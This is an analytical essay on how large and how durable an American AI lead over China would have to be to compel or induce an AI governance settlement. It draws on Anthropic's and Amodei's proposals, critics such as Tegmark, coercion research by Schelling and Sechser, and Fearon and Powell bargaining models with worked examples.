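# How Large and How Lasting an AI Lead Must Be to Force or Induce a Settlement

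## What the question asks and who has answered it

Several strategists, most of them American, argue that a country well ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) could use its lead to secure an agreement on how countries build and use the technology. The rival they have in mind is nearly always China, the only country besides the United States with well-funded companies working close to the frontier, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The lead needed to get a rival to negotiate is presumably longer than a week and shorter than fifty years, but the people who recommend the strategy have written little about where in that range it falls.

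One figure for the size of the lead comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes through which Chinese companies obtain American chips and has curbed distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of its abilities. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. China doesn't match a leap made by a US company in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and the United States gains "significant leverage" to bring Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China makes up the difference by putting AI to work faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

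Anthropic explains in a few sentences how a lead would become leverage. It argues that being ahead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners, so more countries buy American AI and join the coalition that sets norms for it, and the larger coalition then strengthens the lead. Anthropic does not say what Washington would ask of Beijing, what it would give in return, or what it would do if Beijing refused, and it shows no calculation behind the 12 to 24 months. These gaps matter because the company treats a lead as a prerequisite for favorable terms with authoritarian states.

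### What it means to be ahead

The usual measure of a lead is how many months of frontier progress separate the leader from its rival, the follower. A follower twelve months behind has models about as good as the leader's were a year ago.

Besides better models, a country can have more computing power (compute), wider use of AI among its firms and its customers abroad, or better AI-enabled weapons in the field. A large lead in one of these does not guarantee a large lead in another. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put Chinese models about six and a half months behind in late 2026, even though the United States had roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Which country leads in use depends on the measure. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as the chatbot of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has monthly users. But roughly 70% of the derivative models on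 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

Weapons are the least clear case. Anthropic argues that a government can field a new AI capability, such as targeting or coordinating drone swarms, within weeks. If so, a lead in models would become a lead in weapons almost at once. But the company gives no example of an armed force that has moved so fast. Its own second scenario also weakens the argument, because in it China shifts the balance of power with slightly worse models that it deploys better.

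The type of lead matters a lot for bargaining. A threat to cut off chips relies on the lead in compute, and would keep much of its force even if Chinese models caught up. An offer of access to better models is valuable only while those models remain better.

The size of a lead is also different from its duration. As an invented example, suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and the follower moves at the same pace. The lead then lasts indefinitely, although the follower matches each model a year later. Now suppose the follower, because it can copy, covers a month and a half of the leader's past progress every month. The lead then shrinks by half a month each month, falling to six months after one year and to zero after two. If a lead must be at least six months to give any leverage, then the window, the period during which the lead is large enough to use, is one year. Anthropic's figure of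 12 to 24 months is a claim about size. About duration, the company asserts only that the lead is still growing in its good scenario.

### What would count as a settlement

A settlement is an agreement between rivals to limit or share AI development or use that both sides keep. This definition excludes treaties that one side secretly breaks. It also excludes talks on their own, such as the AI dialogue that the United States and China planned to begin in November 2026.

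Settlements differ widely in how much they require of each government. A hotline for AI incidents requires little more than answering and sharing what each government knows. Shared testing rules go further, since each side would have to hold back a model that failed. Verified limits on training are among the most demanding, with inspectors or instruments confirming that neither side is building systems beyond an agreed line. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes a deliberately coarse limit of this kind, a negotiated US–China cap on the gigawatts of additional data centers. It argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will need massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse cap would cause a significant delay.

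China might agree to a hotline even without an American lead, because a hotline would protect China too and require it to give up almost nothing. But a limit that froze computing power at today's ratio would require China to accept inferiority in writing. Leverage is therefore the ability to get terms that the other side would otherwise refuse. An agreement that Beijing would have signed anyway is not evidence of leverage, even if the United States was ahead at the time.

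A leader can pursue such terms by several routes, and strategists have names for them:

- Deterrence is the use of threats to keep a rival from a step it has not yet taken, such as stealing a model.
- Compellence is the use of threats to make a rival do something or stop what it is already doing, such as a training run in progress.
- Inducement is getting agreement by offering something the other side values, such as chips or new medicines.
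- Decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is superiority sufficient for complete world domination.

The last of these leaves little to negotiate, and some of the proposals below are closer to it than their language of bargaining suggests.

### The proposals that rest on a lead

The best-known version comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He called it an "entente strategy", a name he took from a then forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share in AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support, somewhat like the "Atoms for Peace" program for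 nuclear technology. As the circle widened, the remaining adversaries would grow more isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting the bargain.

Amodei asks for a "clear advantage" here but gives no number of months. He adds that even a temporary advantage might be enough, since the democracies may be able to turn it into a durable one. He presents the plan as his current guess and calls his ideas about peace and governance somewhat vague.

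The plan had changed by June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the coalition share chips freely among its members, deny them to adversaries, defend its members against AI attack, and make life outside it steadily less attractive. Less aligned countries could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. As a rough measure of military advantage, he suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Unlike the 2024 version, the essay includes a fallback in which the coalition can still "contain and outcompete" regimes that never join. That would be a stable arrangement of a sort, but it isn't a settlement, and a lead large enough to contain those regimes might not be large enough to get them to agree to one.

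Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a blunter argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He dismisses the hope of a safety treaty in a close race because, if a few months' lead in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be decisive, each side has too much to gain by breaking the agreement and too much to fear from the other breaking it first. He wants the United States to have a "healthy lead" instead, and suggests two years rather than two months. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it would offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in exchange for safety norms and nonproliferation (keeping others from acquiring a dangerous capability). His precedent is the nuclear order, in which Washington helped other states with civilian nuclear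 power if they did not pursue nuclear weapons, and American military power backed the arrangement.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead to give the leader time to make its own systems safe. The leader could "cash in" part of it, say by pausing for six months at a critical point, but would then have less of a lead when it negotiates. If the rival keeps moving at the leader's former pace, a six-month pause would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months.

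Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ on what China would have to concede. Aschenbrenner would not interfere with how the Chinese government rules at home. Amodei's 2024 bargain requires support for a strategy to promote democracy. His 2026 coalition leaves each member full authority over its own affairs but would also require it to reject AI-powered repression, which for the Chinese Communist Party would mean changing how it governs. A ruling party will presumably resist terms of that kind longer than it would resist a limit on training runs, so Amodei's version should need a larger or longer lead, though neither author works this out.

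### Who benefits, and who objects

Anthropic has a commercial stake in the policies it recommends. Chinese developers undercut it on price. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) that DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from its V4 Pro model, compared with $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold such competitors back, and promoting American AI abroad, which Anthropic also recommends, would enlarge the company's market. The timing was also political. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that the company published its scenarios during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

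Some evidence points the other way. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the company had stopped serving firms majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, wherever they operate. This forgoes revenue, though it also shuts out customers who might distill its models. None of this makes the argument about leverage wrong, but it does mean that the 12-to-24-month figure needs support from people with no commercial interest in it.

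When Amodei called in September 2026 for slower progress at the frontier and continued limits on chip exports to China, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called his suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry also rejected the call. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks Beijing was rejecting the premise that China's own progress is the problem, not showing indifference to AI risk. We can infer little from this refusal about what China would accept if it were two years behind. Amodei's strategy predicts that a rival that still expects to catch up will refuse.

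Whether Washington wants a settlement is also uncertain. A lead brings a settlement only if the government that holds it wants one, and Trump said that month that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) judged that neither country trusted the other's motives or wanted to slow down.

Max Tegmark, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the most thorough rejection of the whole approach. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he calls the entente a delusion, because no lead that anyone could attain would end in a stable settlement. He argues that an American sprint to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He also thinks companies are closer to building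 AGI than anyone is to controlling it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, whether it was two months ahead or two years, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

The main disagreement is over whether the leader can control the AI it builds. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that loss of control is possible and want a lead partly to have time to prevent it. Tegmark doubts that the time would be enough. His objection is strongest against leads gained by scaling quickly and weaker against a lead gained by denying chips to the follower, because the leader could keep that lead while developing AI slowly itself.

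Tegmark instead proposes that each country, out of self-interest, adopt binding safety standards, allow AI tools that meet them, and block AGI until someone can show that it is controllable. The United States and China would then harmonize their rules and jointly coerce everyone else into following. This plan doesn't require either country to lead the other, but it does require both governments to reach the same conclusion about AGI independently. Its last step also depends on the two powers having a lead over the rest of the world.

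The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a different complaint, that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to defend itself look threatening to another. On this view, pursuing a lead can make the follower less willing to accept the deal that the lead was meant to bring about.

### Two tests

Anyone who claims that a lead will produce a settlement has two questions to answer. Is the lead large enough for the aim? And does it outlast the talks? The second is easy to neglect, because a lead is at its most impressive when negotiations open, whereas the follower decides whether to sign at the end of them. If the leader starts *L* months ahead, the follower closes *c* months of the gap in each calendar month, the talks take *T* months, and the aim requires a lead of at least *M*, then the leader needs

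*L* − *cT* ≥ *M*.

If the lead shrinks by half a month per month, the illustrative rate used earlier, three years of talks would reduce a lead at the top of Anthropic's range from 24 months to six. A lead at the bottom of the range would be gone after two years. Both sides also have to keep the settlement after signing it, so the inequality must continue to hold unless the terms have by then become worth keeping for their own sake.

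## What threats and offers each require of the stronger side

A leader that wants China to cap its data centers or stop a training run can use threats, offers, or both. The two depend on a lead in different ways, so a lead that is good enough for one may be useless for the other.

### Why compelling is harder than deterring

The economist Thomas Schelling coined the term "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), and explained why it is harder than deterrence. A state that deters prepares its response and waits for the rival to move, while a state that compels has to move first, and often has to hurt the rival until it complies. The stronger side must therefore be able to keep up the pressure for as long as it takes to work. A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion, since nobody carries it out if it succeeds. But a threat to throw a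 bomb unless somebody moves is hard to believe until the bomb has gone off and done its damage.

Compellence also needs a deadline, because without one the target can keep delaying, but the deadline must leave enough time to comply. This limits what a leader can demand. China could perhaps pause a training run within days, but the two governments could not design data center inspections that fast, so a threat that has to succeed within weeks won't produce them.

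Giving in to such a threat is also conspicuous. As Schelling pointed out, the Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO had deterred it from invading Western Europe, but it could hardly claim it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. He thought vague or private demands might be less embarrassing to obey, but that is little help with verified limits on AI, because inspectors make compliance visible.

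Finally, a threat gives the target a choice only if obeying spares it the threatened harm. A state that retreats a mile under threat has to believe it won't then be told to retreat another. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes this harder, because it makes threats more believable and promises of restraint less so. They support the argument with a survey experiment on how Americans respond to a hypothetical coercive dispute with China, which is weak evidence of how leaders in Beijing would reason. Still, the problem looks worse when the lead is growing, since the stronger side could come back a year later with harsher terms and better means of enforcing them.

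Most AI settlements would also face a problem that Schelling saw in any demand for sustained good behavior. China could halt a training run today and restart it next month. Schelling wrote that when compliance takes time, the stronger side needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can repeat. If the leader has lost its lead by next month, it can't repeat the threat.

One of Schelling's examples resembles a cutoff of chips. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy and refused to leave. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. Schelling liked this kind of pressure because it builds up slowly and gives the target no single moment at which to fight back. The pressure worked because the French army depended completely on those supplies. A lead in chips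 gives Washington similar leverage only to the extent that China cannot make, smuggle or do without them. Washington already withholds many advanced chips, so it has used some of this leverage. It can still threaten to tighten the controls or offer to relax them.

### How often compellent threats have worked

The best data on this come from Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). Sechser collected every case he could find in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way and threatened force if it refused. He excluded threats between states already at war, as well as demands that the target accept something the challenger had already seized. The target complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes (41.4%). Challengers that mobilized troops or staged conspicuous maneuvers succeeded half the time, compared with 12.5% for those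 that did neither. Explicit deadlines were rare, so the data do little to confirm Schelling's account of them.

Stronger challengers succeeded less often. Those that outspent their targets on arms got full compliance in 36.2% of episodes, compared with 59.6% for those that spent less. Nuclear-armed challengers facing non-nuclear targets succeeded in six of 33 episodes (18.2%), whereas challengers without that advantage succeeded in 45.8%. Sechser acknowledges that these comparisons include no controls.

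Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) offers an explanation for why weak states resist threats from much stronger ones. A state that gives in to a threat loses what it concedes and also damages its reputation, because others, including the same challenger, learn that it gives in and may demand more. A challenger that understood this could compensate with a smaller demand or a side payment, but strong challengers tend to underestimate the damage to reputation and so offer too little. The paper's example is Finland, which rejected Soviet demands in 1939 despite being far weaker. In the war that followed, the Finns mounted a defense that surprised even themselves, as UVA Batten's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022) recounts.

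This doesn't mean that a state should prefer to be weak, because success rates don't measure how much the challenger asked for. If two states each succeed half the time, but one demands 80% of a disputed province and the other demands 20%, the first has more leverage. Weak states may also make threats only when the odds look unusually good. Yielding doesn't always hurt a state's reputation on balance, either. Treisman (2004) uses a series of models to show that a state with limited resources and several challengers may do best to appease one so that it can deter the others, as imperial Britain did. Sechser's findings support a more modest lesson, that a leader can lose the benefit of its strength by asking for too much.

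### Does nuclear superiority help?

Nuclear weapons are the most lopsided advantage in the historical record, and political scientists disagree about whether they help a state force others to meet its demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that they don't. Such a threat works if the challenger can take what it wants by force or can punish the target without much harm to itself, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. They would destroy a disputed city along with its defenders, and any state that used them to win a dispute would face sanctions, isolation and new enemies.

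*Standoffs*, a chapter of the same authors' later book, reports that nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in 20% of cases and other challengers in 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% in all other cases. These rates are lower than those in Sechser's paper partly because the chapter defines success more strictly, requiring the target to meet every demand before the challenger uses any force. After controlling for other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was not statistically significant. Nuclear challengers do not appear to have picked harder fights, since 51% of their demands concerned territory or leadership, which states usually care about most, compared with 72% of other challengers' demands.

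Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. The side with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a war, so it can run a greater risk and should win more often. He tested this on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents and found that the superior state was more likely to win. In a later version, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. According to South Asian Voices, the 52 pairings come from only 20 crises, so the sample is smaller than it sounds.

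The two studies make somewhat different comparisons. Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compare threats by states that have nuclear weapons with threats by states that don't, and the threatened states include Lesotho and Panama. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones when both sides are nuclear-armed. So nuclear weapons could be useless for threatening Panama even if a larger arsenal helps against Moscow. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested warhead counts and ratios, and found that these had no effect either.

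They also define cases and successes differently. Kroenig took his crises from a standard database, International Crisis Behavior, and *Standoffs* reports that roughly 85% of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. In the Congo hostage crisis of 1964, for example, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union threatened the other, but the database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Moscow denounced a rescue that American aircraft had carried out. The database also does not separate winning by threat from winning by force. Many studies therefore treat the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat because Iraq left Kuwait only after a war.

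Kroenig (2013), in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results bizarre. In 10 of the 29 models in their online appendix, having nuclear weapons made a challenger significantly less likely to succeed, which he took as a sign of a coding problem. The coding does involve judgment. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, the reviewer Kyle Beardsley questioned how Sechser and Fuhrmann decide which state is the challenger, citing the Cuban missile crisis. The data contain only ten nuclear successes, so relabeling one noticeably changes the results.

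Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure is more relevant to a settlement, because a settlement requires the rival to agree, and a leader that gets its way by force hasn't obtained one. Outside support for Kroenig is also limited. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* cites a reassessment that found little evidence that the nuclear balance affects either crises or compellent threats.

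Some newer work suggests that both camps overlook which disputes become crises. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* argues that a vastly weaker state normally gives way before a crisis starts, unless giving way would itself threaten its existence. When a very unequal crisis does occur, the weaker side will therefore risk almost anything, and superiority brings no advantage. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) separate crises that the target could have avoided from those that surprised it. Capabilities should decide the outcome mainly in the surprise crises, because a target that could have avoided a crisis has already taken them into account. An earlier draft of their paper put the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. If Downes and Glaser are right, a lead that Beijing has watched for years is less useful for making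 threats than a sudden, unexpected leap.

*Standoffs* lists two American threats against the Soviet Union that are among the cases closest to a contest between Washington and Beijing, and both succeeded. In 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviets remove their missiles from Cuba, and in 1970 that they stop building a submarine base there. Both demands concerned military sites that American aircraft could photograph. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a nuclear-armed great power will sometimes obey a narrow demand. A demand that China limit its most important new technology would be much broader.

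The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to what a chip embargo can do, since an embargo has far less serious drawbacks for the side that imposes it than a nuclear strike would. It is a better guide to threats of devastating AI-enabled attack, which would share most of those drawbacks. A larger lead helps the stronger side only if it adds to an advantage that side can use without unacceptable consequences for itself.

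### What an offer has to beat

A follower that gets an offer compares it with waiting until it no longer needs what the leader is offering. Suppose, as an invented example, that access to the leader's best models is worth 1 unit a month to the follower until it has models as good, and that it closes one month of the gap every month. In exchange for access, it must accept limits that lose it 10 units in total. The follower would break even if it were ten months behind. At six months behind, it would gain only 6 units from access and refuse, while at thirteen months it would gain 13 and accept.

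The first two rows of the table show this case. The other two rows differ only in how fast the follower catches up.

| Lead at the start | Gap closed per month | Time until the follower catches up | Value of access | Answer to a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 6 months | 6 | refuses |
| 13 months | 1 month | 13 months | 13 | accepts |
| 13 months | 2 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 | refuses |
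| 6 months | half a month | 12 months | 12 | accepts |

In the last two rows, a small lead that lasts lets the leader offer more than a large lead that collapses. The value of the offer depends mainly on *L*/*c*, the size of the lead divided by how fast it shrinks. Size also matters separately, because access to a model that is far ahead is worth more than access to one that is slightly ahead. If the monthly value of access fell in proportion to the gap, from 1 to zero, the total in the last row would be 6 instead of 12, and the follower would refuse.

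Unlike offers, which depend mainly on how long a lead will last, threats depend mainly on how large it is. To succeed, a threat must put more at risk than the follower would lose by complying, which is 10 units plus any loss of reputation from giving in. If the leader can do that much damage this month, the size of its lead in two years matters less. The exception is a threat meant to secure continuing restraint, which the leader must be able to repeat for as long as it wants the restraint to last.

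Offers have a similar problem after signing. The example counts the burden of the limits all at once, but a real follower would bear much of it month by month and could leave the deal once access was no longer worth that month's burden. The offer itself may also lead the follower to leave sooner. *Credible Commitments*, a text on deterrence theory, notes that a promise of aid in return for good behavior requires continuous payment and can strengthen the rival. A follower could distill the AI models it gets access to, which makes the deal more attractive to sign but also easier to leave. Supplying chips creates the same problem, since the follower could use them to train its own models.

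The offer can also fail if the follower doesn't trust the leader to keep providing access. If the follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader will cut off access right after signing, the 13 units are worth only 6.5 to it, and it refuses. It would then accept only if it were more than twenty months behind. Past export controls give Beijing reason to discount an offer this way.

Even a reliable supply creates dependence. Truman could cut off American supplies to De Gaulle's army because the United States had been supplying it as an ally. If China ran its industry on American models, Washington could threaten to withdraw them in the next dispute, so the Chinese government might reasonably prefer worse models of its own.

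Status can have the same effect. If the follower loses another 5 units in prestige at home and abroad by signing as the junior partner, the break-even point rises from ten months to fifteen. A government that regards technological equality as a matter of principle may have no break-even point.

The leader can also reduce what the follower loses by accepting the limits. If the leader accepted similar limits itself, and this cut the follower's loss from 10 units to 5, the follower six months behind in the first row would accept. This might be much easier than adding several months to the lead, but the leader would give up some of the freedom that the lead was supposed to provide.

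### Combining pressure with an offer

Threats and offers often go together in practice. Schelling mentioned the widespread suspicion that the United States had removed its missiles from Turkey as part of a bargain over Cuba, and later disclosures confirmed it. The most famous success of compellence was therefore partly a trade, of the kind Sechser recommends to strong challengers.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler proposes a different mixture, in which one power would press the other into an arrangement that benefits both. Advanced AI, he argues, could let states build defensive weapons on a huge scale and verify what each side has, so that neither could successfully attack the other. States don't pursue this because they don't realize it is possible, because their military institutions exist to win, and because each fears that the other would exploit any concession. The pressure meant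 to overcome these obstacles should consist mostly of warnings, which describe what will follow from the situation anyway, rather than threats, which promise a punishment that the threatener might prefer not to carry out. An example is telling Beijing that an unrestrained race could destroy both countries.

Drexler illustrates the stakes with rough payoffs. If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If they compete, the side that comes to dominate gets 100 and the other gets −100. With these payoffs, a leader should cooperate unless it is at least 97.5% sure of winning, so even a large lead wouldn't justify racing. This threshold depends heavily on the value of cooperation. If cooperation were worth only 50, the leader would race once it was 75% sure. Drexler concedes that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

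Drexler's payoffs also give a state a reason to cheat, because if it is certain its rival will cooperate, it gains 5 more by going for domination than by cooperating. The plan therefore depends on verification and defenses good enough to make cheating fail. Drexler thinks advanced AI can supply both, but he doesn't demonstrate this in the essay.

If Drexler is right, however, the plan hardly needs a lead. Either side can issue the warning, and he says the side under pressure should be welcome to apply similar pressure in return. But warnings alone could get only terms that the rival would accept once it understood its own interests. Drexler also allows the side applying pressure to step up its military preparations if the other refuses. He calls this a natural response rather than a punishment, but Beijing would have trouble telling the difference.

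## How bargaining theory turns a shift in power into better terms

Whether a rival gives in to a threat or accepts an offer depends on what it could get without a deal. Political scientists usually study this with a model that Fearon (1995) used in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to examine why states fight despite the losses it causes them. The model helps explain what has to change before a rival accepts worse terms, and why a growing lead can provoke an attack before it wins any concessions, but it can't be used to calculate how many months of lead are enough.

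### The deals that both sides prefer to fighting

Suppose two countries, a leader (A) and a follower (B), are dividing a prize worth 1, which here is control over how they build AI. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting itself imposes losses of c_A on A and c_B on B, measured as fractions of the prize. On average, A gets p − c_A from a war and B gets 1 − p − c_B. A therefore prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. The deals between these two limits are the bargaining range. It is c_A + c_B wide, so it exists whenever either loss is above zero.

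Fearon's example is two people, A and B, who can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. If A's odds were 70% instead, fighting would be worth $50 to A and $10 to B. A's share in the splits that both prefer to fighting would then range from $50 to $90, up from $30 to $70 with even odds.

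Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that bargaining theory still applies when the prize can't be divided, which is how many people picture a race to superintelligence. The two states could draw lots, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

A rise in p doesn't automatically get A better terms, because the two sides already have some arrangement. Call A's current share q. A's threat to fight is believable only if A would do better by fighting than by leaving things alone, which requires

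p − c_A > q.

Until A passes this threshold, it can grow stronger without B having to concede anything. Beyond it, B would rather concede than fight. The size of the concession depends on who makes the final offer. With p = 0.7, q = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, B would offer A 0.6 if B made the final offer, while A could insist on nearly 0.8 if A made it.

The contest can also be something short of war, such as a chip embargo. If A threatens an embargo, it still matters whether A would be better off imposing it than doing nothing. An embargo would hurt A far less than a war, but A would also gain far less from it.

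### How much stronger the leader has to be

We can connect p to strength with a simple contest function, p = m/(m + 1), where m is the ratio of A's usable power to B's. Equally strong states each win half the time, and a state twice as strong as its rival wins two-thirds of the time. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured m for AI.

Suppose A's current share is q = 0.5. If fighting would do A 0.1 of damage whoever wins, A needs better than a 60% chance of winning, so m must be above 1.5. If the damage would be 0.4, perhaps because B can retaliate severely, A needs better than a 90% chance, so m must be above 9. Four times the damage therefore raises the required ratio sixfold. If the damage would be 0.5, no ratio is enough, because A would need a chance of winning above 100%.

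These thresholds assume that strength translates into victory rather gradually. With a more decisive technology, a small advantage in strength would win most wars. We can represent this by raising m to the power k, so that p = mᵏ/(mᵏ + 1). A state three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of the time when k is 1 and 90% of the time when k is 2.

| Cost of fighting to A | Chance of winning A must exceed | Ratio needed if k = 1 | Ratio needed if k = 2 | Ratio needed if k = 4 |
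|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 0.45 | 95% | 19 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | no ratio | no ratio | no ratio |

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be decisive means that k is high, or that a few months of progress make a very large difference to m. Suppose that usable power doubled with every year of frontier progress and that the two countries were otherwise equal. Then A would need a lead of about seven months to reach a power ratio of 1.5, and just over three years to reach 9. If power doubled every four months, A would need a little over two months and about thirteen months. Both doubling times are guesses. AI benchmark scores aren't enough to determine the actual one, because power also depends on what a country does with its models.

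The costs are just as uncertain as m. As Fearon points out, c_A measures what a state loses by fighting relative to what it stands to gain. The same war would be far out of proportion to a cap on data centers, but might look acceptable to a government that otherwise expected to be at its rival's mercy. A lead can also lower c_A directly by letting A block B's retaliation. In the first column of ratios, lowering c_A from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the required ratio from 9 to 1.5, but a state that can fight a nuclear power at so little cost is already close to decisive superiority.

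### Why a growing lead can provoke an attack

So far A's strength has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that A's chance of winning is about to rise from p₁ to p₂ and then stay there. The two states divide a new prize worth 1 each period, and each values next period's prize at δ times the current one, where δ is between 0 and 1. In Fearon's version, A makes a demand each period, and B either accepts it or fights. B's cost of war, c_B, is now a one-time loss.

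Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would accept without fighting, which is p₂ + c_B(1 − δ) in every period. A could promise to ask for less, but nobody can enforce the promise. The most it can actually deliver is the whole of the current prize, before its power rises. If even that doesn't make up for what B will lose later, B fights now. The condition is

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

For example, let δ be 0.9, which makes the whole series of prizes worth 10 today. A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 70%, and a war would reduce B's payoff by 2. If B fights now, it expects half of the 10, less 2 for the war, which leaves 3. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this period, and after that A takes 0.9 of every prize. B's remaining tenth of each later prize is worth a total of 0.9 today, so waiting gives it at most 1.9. B therefore attacks, even though an even split in every period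 would have been worth 5 to each side.

B attacks here because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It has not misjudged A's strength or intentions, and it does not expect A to attack it.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose to 70% in four steps of five percentage points, B would not attack, because A could compensate it for each small loss as it happened. But A could then take only 0.25 of the first prize, half of what it would win on average in a war, and it would get 0.9 only after its power had stopped growing. So in this model, a leader doesn't get its best terms while its lead is growing fast, because it has to give its rival enough to prevent an attack.

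Powell generalizes the result in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004). Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side gets as much as it could secure by force. The same logic applies to revolutions and civil wars.

In Fearon's condition, B suffers the losses from war once but wins or loses the prize forever, so a very patient B gives those losses little weight. Powell's 2006 paper avoids this by assuming that war destroys a fraction d of the current prize and every later one. If both states are patient, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of the prize, 25 points if it destroys 20%, and 43 points if it destroys 30%. From even odds, A's chance can't rise by more than 50 points, so B would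 never attack for this reason if war destroyed a third of the prize or more. The prospect of a very destructive war thus protects a leader while its lead is growing, but it also makes the leader's own threats harder to believe.

### Would a jump in AI cause a preventive war?

A sudden jump in AI capability is the kind of shift that is dangerous in the model. If AI systems sped up AI research, the balance of power could move a long way before two governments had agreed on how to compensate the loser. B's best time to act would be before A could turn its new models into weapons or bargaining power. B might also have options that would harm it less than war, and a smaller shift would be enough to make them worthwhile. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

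A leader could try to borrow against its future gains to pay its rival now. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard model to see how much this would help. One result is that less probable but more extreme power shifts are the most dangerous. Superintelligence would arguably be such a shift, at least to a government that thinks it unlikely.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts that the fear of decline caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk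 one.

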